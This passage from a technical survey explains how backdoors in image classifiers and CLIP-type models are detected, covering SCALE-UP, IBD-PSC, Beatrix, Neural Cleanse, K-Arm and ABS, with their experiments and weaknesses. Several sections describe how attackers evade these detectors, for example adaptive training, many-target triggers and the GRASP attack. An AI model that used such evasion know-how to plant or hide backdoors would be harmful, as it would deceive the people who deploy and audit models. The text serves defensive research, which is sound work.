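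Guo and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the label stays the same, but its assumptions differ greatly from the experimental conditions. It treats the network as a simpler model that classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. It applies as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones, but the experiments poisoned at most 10% of the training set. The proof also lets pixel values grow without limit, whereas pixel values in real images have a maximum.

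Capping multiplied pixel values at 255 can make a trigger disappear. Suppose the trigger is a white square with pixel values of 255 on a grey background with values of 100. Multiplying by 3 would give 765 and 300, but both become 255, so the square vanishes into a white area. On a dark background with values of 20, the same multiplication gives 255 and 60, and the square remains visible. The cap can also cause false alarms. A clean image of only pure black and white pixels has values of 0 and 255, which no multiplier changes, so every copy keeps its label and the image gets the highest possible score. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe both problems in *IBD-PSC*.

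They also measured SCALE-UP's false alarms on CIFAR-10. For a network with the BadNets backdoor, it wrongly flagged 29.0% of clean images from most classes and 72.7% of those from the target class. Its AUC for the same attack was 0.96, so it ranked images well but its threshold was poorly chosen. With five copies, the score can take only six values, so an operator has few thresholds to choose from.

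Guo and colleagues note that SCALE-UP may also degrade sharply if the attack success rate is low, and that it may fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, perhaps because the network learns clean images so thoroughly that scaling doesn't change their predicted labels either. When the researchers trained a network specifically to evade SCALE-UP, the method's AUC fell to 0.467. However, small amounts of random noise often stopped the resulting backdoor from working, so an operator could add noise to incoming images as a second defence.

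SCALE-UP can also be used to check a whole model for a backdoor. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) uses it this way as a baseline, combining its scores over a set of test images because the defender has no triggered images.

### Multiplying the network's parameters

Parameters have no maximum value, so Hou and colleagues leave the image alone and scale part of the network. They chose batch normalisation layers, which many image networks contain. Such a layer takes an activation *a*, subtracts the mean *μ*, divides by the standard deviation *σ*, and applies two learned numbers, *γ* and *β*:

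output = *γ* · (*a* − *μ*) / *σ* + *β*

IBD-PSC multiplies the scale *γ* and shift *β* of batch-normalization layers by 1.5, starting with the last such layer and working backwards. It stops when the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of a small clean set. It then makes four more versions of the network, each with one more scaled layer than the one before. For each incoming image, it averages the probability that the five altered versions give to the label the original network chose, and flags the image if the average exceeds 0.9. The method requires white-box access and, in the experiments, 100 clean images in total.

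Hou and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which each class's activations follow a normal distribution. They argue that a backdoor gives the target class the widest distribution, because it must cover triggered images of every kind. Values far from the centre are then most likely to come from the target class. For example, if an ordinary class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target class has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of −1 is about nine times as likely under the ordinary class. At −6, the target class is more than 1,000 times as likely, even though −6 is further from the target's mean. Scaling therefore pushes clean images out of their own class and towards the target, while triggered images stay in the target class.

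If this explanation were complete, clean images of the target class would also keep their label and set off false alarms. With BadNets, IBD-PSC flagged only 0.20% of these images and 1.88% of clean images from other classes. But with WaNet, it flagged 69.2% of clean images from the target class and 8.16% of the others, or about 14% of all clean images if there are ten classes of equal size. The AUC for WaNet was still 0.98.

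Hou and colleagues compared IBD-PSC with STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo, which checks how consistently an image's label withstands different kinds of corruption. They used the same ResNet-18 architecture throughout and ran the other methods using their official code with default settings. The table gives the AUC for seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
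| BadNets | Small patch | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Blend | Faint pattern mixed into the image | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| PhysicalBA | Patch that varies in place and appearance | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| IAD | Different pattern for each input | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| ISSBA | Faint noise, different for each input | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
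| BATT | Spatial transformation | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

SCALE-UP's score on WaNet here is much lower than the 0.918 that Guo and colleagues reported. They used a deeper network, ResNet-34, and added noisy copies of the test images, either of which might contribute to the difference. On a 200-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, SCALE-UP fell to 0.56 on WaNet, 0.53 on Blend and 0.32 on IAD, while IBD-PSC never scored below 0.967. The comparison that ranks IBD-PSC higher comes from its own inventors, but SCALE-UP's uneven results suggest that its success depends heavily on the network and dataset as well as the trigger.

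Hou and colleagues report that IBD-PSC is effective against 13 attacks, including the source-specific TaCT. They also trained backdoored networks to classify clean images correctly after scaling, which should remove the signal. The AUC stayed above 0.93 in all but one of the reported settings, where it fell to 0.82 with WaNet. They attribute this robustness to IBD-PSC choosing its layers by measuring the error rate on clean images afresh for each network, so that it usually scales different layers from those the attacker trained against.

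### Comparing activations with those of the predicted class

Beatrix, by Ma and colleagues, examines the network's inner activations without altering the image or the network. The network may label a triggered stop sign "speed limit", but the activations may still differ from those for real speed limit signs. Beatrix measures this difference with Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features respond in the same places.

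Suppose a layer has two channels, each with activations at three positions in the image. For one image the channels are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). To get the Gram matrix entry for the pair, multiply the two activations at each position and add the products: 0 + 0 + 4 = 4. For another image they are (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 0), which gives 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. Each channel contains the same three numbers in both images, so its average is unchanged, but the features coincide less in the second. In general, if *v* is the matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

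*G* = *v* *v*ᵀ

The diagonal entries of Beatrix's Gram matrix describe single channels, and the other entries describe pairs of channels. For higher-order versions, Beatrix raises every activation to a power *p*, computes the Gram matrix of the results and takes the *p*-th root of each entry. This gives more weight to strong activations. Ma and colleagues found little benefit beyond the fourth order.

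Products of pairs of features can reveal a backdoor that leaves the features' averages almost unchanged. If a vector of activations has mean *u* and covariance *S*, the expected value of its Gram matrix is *uu*ᵀ + *S*, so clean and triggered images with the same mean can have different Gram matrices. SCAn, the detector from Tang and colleagues' *Demon in the Variant*, relies on differences in means and assumes normal distributions with equal covariance. But Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of the features they tested did not follow a normal distribution.

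For a layer with 512 channels, the Gram matrices would yield more than 500,000 numbers per image across four orders. That is far too many to estimate how they vary together from a handful of clean images, so Beatrix treats each number separately. For each class, it finds the median over the clean images and the median absolute deviation, a measure of typical distance from the median that is less sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation. It accepts values within ten such deviations of the median. For values outside that range, it measures the excess relative to the nearer limit, then averages over all the numbers to get the image's score. The operator sets the alarm threshold using held-out clean images, for instance so that 95% of them pass.

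Beatrix requires white-box access and clean images from every class. Ma and colleagues used 30 per class on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, a face dataset and a subset of ImageNet. They compared runtime tests on 4,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, half of which contained triggers. Against IAD, the input-dependent attack, Beatrix had an F1 score of 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on GTSRB, while SCAn scored 33.0% and 75.3%. Against fixed triggers, Beatrix scored 97.2% and 98.1%. Its calculations took about 0.035 milliseconds per image, compared with 40 milliseconds for STRIP and 110 for SentiNet.

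STRIP caught only 20.9% of triggered images in the IAD test on CIFAR-10, and fewer than half of its alarms were correct, which gave it an F1 score of 28.3%. Ma and colleagues argue that blending breaks the match between an input-dependent trigger and its image. But Hou and colleagues measured an F1 score of 90.7% for STRIP on the same attack and dataset, and STRIP also did well against the attack in tests by Le and colleagues. The weakness Ma and colleagues found is therefore not a general property of input-dependent triggers, although the advantage of Beatrix over SCAn may well be real.

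Beatrix can also identify the attacker's target label from past inputs. For each label, it compares the images it flagged with those it passed, then looks for a label with an unusually large difference between the two groups. Ma and colleagues tested this on 43 backdoored GTSRB networks, each with a different target. Beatrix found 41 of the 43 targets and wrongly flagged about 6 of the 1,806 other labels. An all-to-all backdoor disrupts this comparison because no label stands out from the rest, though most labels still showed larger differences than clean labels in a network with a single target.

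These comparisons cover fixed and input-dependent triggers but not source-specific ones, which should be harder for Beatrix to detect because they change the activations less.

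## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the smallest trigger for each label

Unlike STRIP, SentiNet and Beatrix, Neural Cleanse examines the trained model before any triggered input arrives. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to every image. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably a trigger for that label.

Take a clean network that distinguishes 43 kinds of traffic sign. A single patch that made it read all the others as speed limit signs would have to outweigh the features of 42 different signs, so it would probably have to be large. If the network has a backdoor, a sticker of a few pixels is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), express this premise as an inequality. If *δ*(*t*) is the smallest change that sends every input to the target label *t*, and |*T*| is the size of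 the attacker's trigger, then

*δ*(*t*) ≤ |*T*| ≪ *δ*(*i*) for every other label *i*

The first part is true by definition if the trigger works on every input, because the trigger is then a change that sends them all to *t*. The second part assumes that the attacker chose a small trigger and that the other labels are hard to reach without a backdoor, and either assumption might be wrong.

### Searching for a mask and a pattern

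Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger by a pattern *Δ*, which gives the colour of every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Stamping the trigger on an image *x* produces

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ*

The mask sets how much of the pattern replaces the image at each pixel, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For example, if a pixel has a value of 100, the pattern has a value of 200 there and the mask is 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 125. An attacker's sticker needs only mask values of 0 and 1, but values in between allow gradient descent to change the mask gradually.

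For each label *t*, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + *λ* · |*m*|

Here *f* is the network, and the loss measures how far its output is from *t*, over a set of clean images. The term |*m*| is the sum of all mask values, so 16 fully covered pixels and 64 pixels with a mask value of 0.25 both give a size of 16. A higher *λ* yields a smaller mask that may work less reliably. Wang and colleagues adjusted *λ* during the search so that the network classified more than 99% of the clean images as *t* when the trigger was stamped on them.

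The search doesn't change the network's weights, but it needs gradients through them, so it requires white-box access. It also needs clean images. The main experiments used the training set, and using half of the test set instead gave the same verdict on every network.

### Deciding when a mask is suspiciously small

Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes across the labels of one network, because mask sizes depend on the images and the classes, and no single size separates triggers from harmless patches. It computes the median mask size and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the mask sizes from that median. It then multiplies the deviation by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by the scaled deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a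 label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median size is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 10, which becomes about 14.8 after scaling. The label at 20 is 77.5 below the median, so its index is 77.5 ÷ 14.8, or about 5.2, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The label at 80 has an index of 1.2 and passes. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the label at 20 would score only about 2.7, because its small mask lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

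A threshold of 2 is low for a network with many labels. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. If the mask sizes in a clean network were drawn independently from a normal distribution, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21% with 10 labels and 63% with 43. Neural Cleanse can avoid most of these alarms only if unusually small masks are rarer in clean networks than a normal distribution implies.

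### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in four networks, which recognised MNIST digits, GTSRB traffic signs, the faces of 65 people (PubFig) and the faces of 1,283 people (YouTube Face). The trigger was a white square in the bottom-right corner that covered about 1% of the image. They also tested two face networks with 2,622 labels that other researchers had backdoored with the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. One trigger was a square and the other resembled a watermark, and each covered 7% of the image.

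All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. Neural Cleanse found the right target every time, but it also flagged 23 harmless labels in the YouTube Face network and one in the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger. A normal distribution would put about 29 of 1,283 labels beyond the threshold by chance, although the clean YouTube Face network had none beyond it.

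The recovered triggers caused at least 97.5% of images to be classified as the target label, but they did not always resemble the attacker's triggers. The table compares the size of each recovered trigger with the original's, and shows the overlap between the neurons the two activate. The overlap is the number of neurons in the most important 1% for both triggers, divided by the number in the most important 1% for at least one.

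| Network | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the original. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere and looked different. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Trojan Attack's side effects on other neurons, which let many patterns activate the backdoor. The search then finds the smallest of these patterns, which may not be the one the attacker used.

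This difference matters to a defender who wants to repair the network. Wang and colleagues disabled 30% of the neurons in one layer of the Trojan Attack network with the square, starting with those that the recovered trigger activated most. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining was more effective. After one pass over images that carried the recovered trigger but had correct labels, the attacker's trigger worked at most 6.7% of the time in any of the six networks.

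### Large triggers and many targets

Neural Cleanse misses a backdoor if the trigger is about as large as the patches that other labels need. On GTSRB, it could detect white squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, but with larger squares the reconstructed patch was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues explain that a network with more labels generally needs larger patches for its clean labels, so a larger trigger can still be noticeably smaller than those patches.

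An attacker can also plant separate triggers for many labels, so that small masks are no longer unusual. If three of the ten labels in the earlier example had masks of size 20 and the rest stayed near 100, each of the three could still score 5.2. If five labels had masks of 20 and the others had 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115, the median would fall to 60 and the median deviation would rise to 40, so the five infected labels would score only 0.7. In experiments, Neural Cleanse could detect up to 3 infected labels out of 10 on MNIST, 24 out of 65 on PubFig and 375 out of 1,283 on YouTube Face. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected.

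In these tests, the search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, so someone who looked at the patches could have noticed them even though the outlier test did not flag them. Both the search and the outlier test should fail on an all-to-all backdoor, because its trigger does not send every image to one label.

Several triggers with the same target cause a milder problem. Wang and colleagues backdoored a GTSRB network with nine triggers, white squares in different positions that all led to one label. A single search found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and retraining reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

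### Source-specific triggers and image filters

If a trigger works only on stop signs, a patch that sends all signs to the target label may have to be as large as in a clean network. Neural Cleanse can instead search each pair of labels for a patch that sends images from the first label to the second. Wang and colleagues found a backdoor this way in one MNIST network, where the trigger worked on only one class, but left a detailed evaluation to later work.

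Searching every pair becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. With *N* labels there are *N* × (*N* − 1) pairs, or 90 for MNIST and more than 1.6 million for YouTube Face. One search on YouTube Face took 14.6 seconds on average, so searching every label took 5.2 hours. At the same speed, searching every pair would take about nine months. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a TrojAI model with only 23 classes within 15 hours.

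Image filters conflict with the assumption that a trigger is small. Halving the brightness of a 32 × 32 image is equivalent to stamping a black pattern with a mask of 0.5 everywhere. This mask has a size of 512, whereas a 4 × 4 sticker has a size of 16. Other filters, such as one that halves only the blue values, don't fit the formula. The mask acts on all three colours together and the pattern is the same for every image, so no mask and pattern can halve the blue values without also changing red and green in some images.

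Later methods therefore change the kinds of trigger the search can represent. Reese and colleagues describe two that came out of TrojAI. FeatureRE adds constraints on the network's inner features, on the assumption that triggered inputs differ from clean ones there in a consistent direction. It classified 93% of models correctly in tests that included the warping attack WaNet. UNICORN learns a transformation of the image, for example into frequencies, and applies the mask and pattern to the result. Its recovered triggers succeeded 95.6% of the time on average across eight attacks. That figure measures how well the triggers work on backdoored models, not how often UNICORN would raise a false alarm on a clean one.

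### Natural features that act like triggers

Neural Cleanse can mistake a natural trojan for a planted one. In a clean TrojAI model, Shen and colleagues found a small pattern that made the model classify one traffic sign as another. The two signs looked alike, and the pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign. Neural Cleanse classified this model as backdoored.

Shen and colleagues noticed that such patches tend to work in both directions. If pasting a dog's nose onto pictures of cats makes a network classify them as dogs, pasting a small cat feature onto pictures of dogs will probably make it classify them as cats. A planted source-specific trigger usually works in only one direction. In one backdoored model, a tiny patch changed the prediction from class 13 to class 1, but the reverse change was much harder to produce. Their scanner therefore searches for a patch in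 each direction and treats the pair of classes as natural if both patches are small. This check could miss a backdoor if the attacker chose two classes that already looked alike.

Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, compares the features that a recovered trigger changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets are mostly the same, it treats the trigger as natural. According to Reese and colleagues, adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

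### A generator in place of clean images

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the premise of Neural Cleanse but does not require clean data. It first makes substitute images by model inversion, adjusting an input for each class until the network assigns that class a high probability. It then trains a second network, the generator, to produce triggers. The generator takes random numbers *z* and a label *t* and outputs a perturbation *G*(*z*, *t*), which DeepInspect adds to the substitute images.

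The generator's loss has three terms. The first is low when the inspected network assigns the altered images to *t*. The second, standard in generative adversarial networks, is meant to keep altered images hard to tell from the originals. The third penalises perturbations whose total size exceeds a limit. After training, one generator can supply triggers for every label, and an outlier test flags any label with an unusually small perturbation. The test estimates the normal spread only from labels whose perturbations are smaller than the median, since large perturbations are not suspicious.

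DeepInspect distinguished all five backdoored networks in the main experiment from their clean versions. In a further test on GTSRB with square triggers of different sizes, it detected them all, while Neural Cleanse missed those of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels. But Chen and colleagues ran both methods on substitute images, whereas Neural Cleanse had detected triggers of up to 14 × 14 pixels with real images. When they gave DeepInspect clean data too, the two methods performed about equally well. DeepInspect's main advantage is therefore that it works with poor images.

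A shared generator also saves time when there are many labels. DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on a network with 1,000 labels and 9.7 times as fast on one with 2,622, though it was slower on MNIST and GTSRB. Chen and colleagues describe the method as black-box because it uses only the network's output probabilities. But training a generator in the usual way requires gradients through the inspected network, so a defender who can see only the probabilities would have to estimate those gradients from many extra queries.

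### Penalties for implausible triggers

The search in Neural Cleanse always returns some mask, even for a clean label, and many of these masks look nothing like a sticker. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, examined the masks from a clean and a backdoored traffic sign network. The false ones were often very large, scattered across the image or placed over the sign itself. Even the mask for the real trigger covered extra pixels around it. TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults:

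- The size penalty grows with the values in the mask and with any colour in the pattern outside the masked area.
- The scatter penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. A solid block of 2 × 2 pixels away from the image's edge scores 8, while four isolated pixels score 16.
- The blocking penalty is high if the network no longer recognises the correct sign after the masked area has been blanked out.
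- The overlay penalty is high if the trigger alone, on an otherwise blank image, fails to produce the target label. This pushes the search towards the pixels that matter most.

TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score based on the trigger's size and scatter, how well it works, and whether the rest of the image remains recognisable. Guo and colleagues report much better detection than with Neural Cleanse, which they say fails almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and position vary. This conflicts with the original experiments, in which Neural Cleanse detected triangles and checkerboards on GTSRB and squares of many sizes. Each group tested its own method, and neither set of results shows how the other group's settings would have changed the outcome.

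The blocking penalty makes TABOR depend on where the attacker puts the trigger. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of the image, because a trigger in the middle might hide the object. But in the physical example from BadNets, the sticker was on the stop sign. If removing such a sticker also removes part of the sign that the network needs, TABOR penalises the real trigger.

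### Spending effort on promising labels

Neural Cleanse has a faster mode for networks with many labels. It runs the trigger search on every label for a few steps, then continues only with the labels whose masks are smallest. On YouTube Face, this reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 hours and still found the target. Shen and colleagues found that the early ranking is often misleading. In one TrojAI model with 14 labels, the target's mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so a scanner that kept only the five labels with the smallest masks would have discarded it. Selecting labels this way gave an average accuracy of 58% on the training models from the first four TrojAI rounds.

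The K-Arm scanner never discards a label permanently because of an early mask. Its name comes from a reinforcement learning problem in which a gambler must divide a fixed number of plays among *K* slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each "arm" is a search for one target or one pair of labels. K-Arm first runs every search for two short rounds. It then repeatedly chooses one search to continue, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, but sometimes choosing others at random. In one model, the target's mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round, when it became the smallest. A preliminary screening also removes unlikely arms to save time.

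Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on more than 4,000 TrojAI models and report 31% better accuracy than Neural Cleanse. Reese and colleagues report that it cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and an earlier scanner that starts from neurons. The Purdue University team behind K-Arm reached AUCs between 0.90 and 0.92 in the first four TrojAI rounds on image classification. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) reports that the first three rounds each contained 1,000 or more traffic sign models, half of them backdoored, with polygons and filters as triggers. The K-Arm paper excludes filters, so the team's AUCs may also reflect other techniques. These AUCs are still a better guide to what inversion can achieve than perfect results on five or six networks.

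### Inversion on image models in 2025 and 2026

In their 2026 report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. But they also say it depends on triggers being consistent and small in the network's features. GRASP, an attack developed within the programme, evaded gradient-based inversion while its backdoor remained effective.

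Object detectors draw labelled boxes around the objects in a picture, so a scanner must consider which box to change as well as which label to reach. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took 50 hours per model on average, while the competition allowed 10 minutes. ODSCAN shortens the search by choosing likely pairs of classes in advance and concentrating on the boxes whose confidence in the target label rises. It also restricts candidate patches to polygons. On 594 models, ODSCAN's average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

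According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), composite triggers, which combine several elements, remain difficult for Neural Cleanse and its extensions. The survey also describes DeBackdoor, which searches for triggers when the defender has very little data, and reports that its detection is near-perfect across several architectures and attacks. TrojAI researchers studied a related case, in which a model that answers questions about pictures has a backdoor that needs one trigger in the image and another in the text. Their method, TIJO, searches for both triggers together and raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

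*InverTune* (2025) adapts trigger inversion to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It keeps the mask and pattern but optimises them through CLIP's embeddings, the vectors CLIP uses to compare images with text. The search typically converges within a few hundred steps. The paper claims that the method can reconstruct even triggers that transform the whole image. A mask that covers the whole image can imitate such a change, but its size no longer helps to distinguish a backdoored label from a clean one. InverTune uses the recovered trigger mainly to find and repair the affected parts of the model.

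*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) drops the mask and instead limits how much each pixel may change, so it no longer assumes that the trigger covers few pixels. For each class, it searches for a perturbation that raises the target's logit above the highest logit of any other class, then checks whether one class is an outlier. The defender needs white-box access, a list of possible target classes, and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from outside the model's task. The list is easy to supply for a classifier with fixed labels, but harder for a version of CLIP that accepts any caption as a label.

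## Artificial brain stimulation: finding the neurons that a trigger drives

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger among the pixels, separately for every label. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) first searches the network for neurons that a trigger might drive, then reconstructs triggers only for the most suspicious ones. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) modelled ABS on electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique in which researchers pass currents of different strengths into part of a brain and observe the reactions. ABS likewise sets one artificial neuron to a range of activations and records how each label's logit changes.

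The method assumes that each target label has only one trigger, that the trigger works on nearly any input, and that changing a single neuron's activation is enough to raise the target's logit above the others. The defender needs white-box access and at least one clean image per label.

Liu and colleagues derive these premises from the way attackers usually poison data. The training set contains the same pictures with and without the trigger, under different labels. The two copies differ only in the trigger, so gradient descent learns it as a strong feature of the target label, and one neuron or a small group should come to represent it. Liu and colleagues call such neurons compromised.

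They illustrate the effect with two neurons in one layer. A clean network predicts "car" only for a limited range of combinations of the two activations. The backdoored version also predicts "car" whenever the first neuron's activation is near 70, whatever the activation of the second. A defender who starts from any clean image and varies the first neuron's activation will therefore find the same peak in the output for "car", so one image per label can be enough.

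### Varying one neuron

ABS runs a clean image through the network and records every activation in one layer. It then replaces the activation of one neuron with a value *x*, keeps the others as recorded, and runs the remaining layers. The neuron stimulation function, *Z*ₜ(*x*), is the resulting logit of label *t* as a function of *x*. Each combination of neuron, label and image has its own function.

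Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so relu(*s*) = max(0, *s*). In these networks, stimulation functions consist of straight segments. When only *x* varies, a neuron in the next layer outputs relu(*w* · *x* + *c*), where *w* is its weight for the varied neuron and *c* is the combined contribution of everything held fixed. This output is zero on one side of a turning point at *x* = −*c*/*w* and a sloping line on the other. Later layers add up such functions and apply ReLU again, which can create new turning points but no curves.

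Suppose three neurons in the next layer begin to respond when *x* passes 60, 70 and 80, and feed into the target's logit with weights of 1, −2 and 1. Then

*Z*(*x*) = relu(*x* − 60) − 2 · relu(*x* − 70) + relu(*x* − 80)

At *x* = 65 the logit is 5, at 70 it is 10, and at 75 it is 15 − 10 = 5. At 80 it is 20 − 20 = 0, and at 100 it is 40 − 60 + 20 = 0. The function peaks at 70 and is zero outside 60 to 80. A trigger that drives the neuron to 70 therefore adds 10 to the target's logit, and a clean image that leaves it at 20 adds nothing.

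An exact calculation has to find every turning point. If each layer has *N* neurons, the first layer after the varied neuron can create *N* turning points, and the next can create *N* more in every segment between them. The worst-case running time over *k* layers is therefore O(*N*ᵏ). With three layers of 100 neurons each, there could be about a million turning points. Liu and colleagues found far fewer in practice, but their exact program still took hours on a complex network such as ResNet.

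ABS therefore samples each function at selected values of *x*. In the example above, samples at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 all give zero and miss the peak. ABS adds samples wherever three neighbouring ones do not lie roughly on a straight line, but these five do. It therefore also staggers the sample positions from label to label. Suppose the logit for "stop" dips between 60 and 80, and ABS samples it at 30, 50, 70 and 90. The low value at 70 breaks the straight line, so ABS takes further samples there and finds the target's peak as well. ABS could still miss a peak if every label's samples lay roughly on a straight line.

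To choose the range of *x*, ABS starts at the clean image's activation and moves outwards in both directions. It stops when the slopes of all the labels' functions have stayed constant over a series of samples. Before it stops in the direction of higher activations, it takes increasingly long steps to check that the slopes remain constant.

### Choosing the candidates

For each neuron and label, ABS measures how far the peak of the stimulation function rises above the label's logit for the unaltered image. It does this for every image that doesn't already belong to the label and keeps the smallest rise. For each neuron, it then subtracts the second-largest label's rise from the largest, and it ranks the neurons by this difference. The table shows three invented neurons, each of which affects "speed limit" the most.

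| Neuron | Rise for "speed limit" on three images | Smallest rise | Smallest rise for the next label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 10 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 15, 2, 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 12, 11, 13 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Neuron A behaves as a compromised neuron should. Neuron B has a large effect on some images and hardly any on another, which conflicts with the premise that the trigger works on every image. Neuron C raises the scores of two labels together and probably represents a feature that they share. Liu and colleagues saw a clean neuron of this kind in a CIFAR-10 network. In most of their experiments, ABS kept the ten neurons with the largest gaps.

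### Reconstructing a trigger from a neuron

A large gap does not prove that a neuron is compromised, because real images might not produce the activation at the peak. In a backdoored MNIST network, Liu and colleagues compared a clean neuron and a compromised neuron whose stimulation functions looked similar. The clean neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8 on real images, and at that level it had no effect on the label. An image with the trigger raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

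ABS therefore tries to build a trigger for each candidate. It uses a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but aims at the neuron instead of the label. If *x* now stands for the clean image and *x*′ for the altered one, the search minimises

*w*₁ · *f*₂ − *w*₂ · *f*₁ + *w*₃ · |*m*| − *w*₄ · SSIM(*x*, *x*′)

The four weights *w* set the balance between these terms:

- *f*₁ is the candidate's activation on the altered image. The minus sign makes the search increase it.
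- *f*₂ is the change in the activations of the layer's other neurons. Keeping it small recreates the conditions of the stimulation test, where only one neuron changed.
- |*m*| is the size of the mask. If it exceeds a set maximum, usually 6% of the image, the search adds a much larger penalty.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how alike two images look. It matters for filter triggers, which could otherwise distort the picture beyond recognition.

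The search usually fails for a clean neuron because any change to the image that raises its activation also alters the activations of many other neurons. A compromised neuron should be easier to activate separately, since the trigger has to work regardless of the rest of the image.

A filter has no patch to recover, so ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a simple transformation. It learns weights that combine each pixel's value with the maximum, minimum and average of its neighbourhood to produce a new pixel. The same weights apply to every image, although the resulting pixel changes differ. One such layer can imitate simple colour filters, but Liu and colleagues leave more complex transformations to later work.

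ABS uses 30% of the clean images for the search and the rest to test the reconstructed trigger. In the original design, it compares the trigger's success rate with the rates obtained from 100 random neurons and flags the network if the trigger's rate is an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* uses a simpler rule from the released code and flags any network whose reconstructed trigger has a success rate above 88%.

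### Results on 321 networks

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, giving it one image per label. They trained most of the backdoored networks themselves, using five patches, two faint perturbations and two Instagram filters as triggers. The table gives the success rates of the reconstructed triggers. USTS is a set of US traffic scenes in which the network must also locate the signs.

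| Dataset | Backdoored networks | Clean networks | Success rate, backdoored | Highest success rate, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92 | 80 | 90–100% | 80% |
| GTSRB | 70 | 60 | 93–100% | 65% |
| ImageNet | 9 | 1 | 90–100% | 20% |
| VGG-Face (faces) | 2 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Age (age groups) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 38% |
| USTS | 3 | 1 | 77–98% | 5% |

The gap between backdoored and clean networks was wide on most datasets. A threshold of 88% would have passed every clean network but missed at least the USTS network whose reconstructed trigger worked 77% of the time. The evidence on false alarms comes almost entirely from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, because the other datasets had one clean network each. With one image per label, CIFAR-10 had only ten images, so a single image can shift the success rate by ten percentage points or more.

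Liu and colleagues found that the "triggers" with the highest success rates in clean CIFAR-10 networks resembled deer antlers and made the networks label images "deer". Most deer in the training data have antlers, and the networks had learned to associate the two so strongly that adding antlers to a picture of something else could change its label.

ABS also worked fairly well without real images. Liu and colleagues scanned 23 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks using one artificial image per label, made by model inversion. The success rate fell below 80% for three of the networks. The artificial images activated their own labels unusually strongly, which made the images harder to switch to another label.

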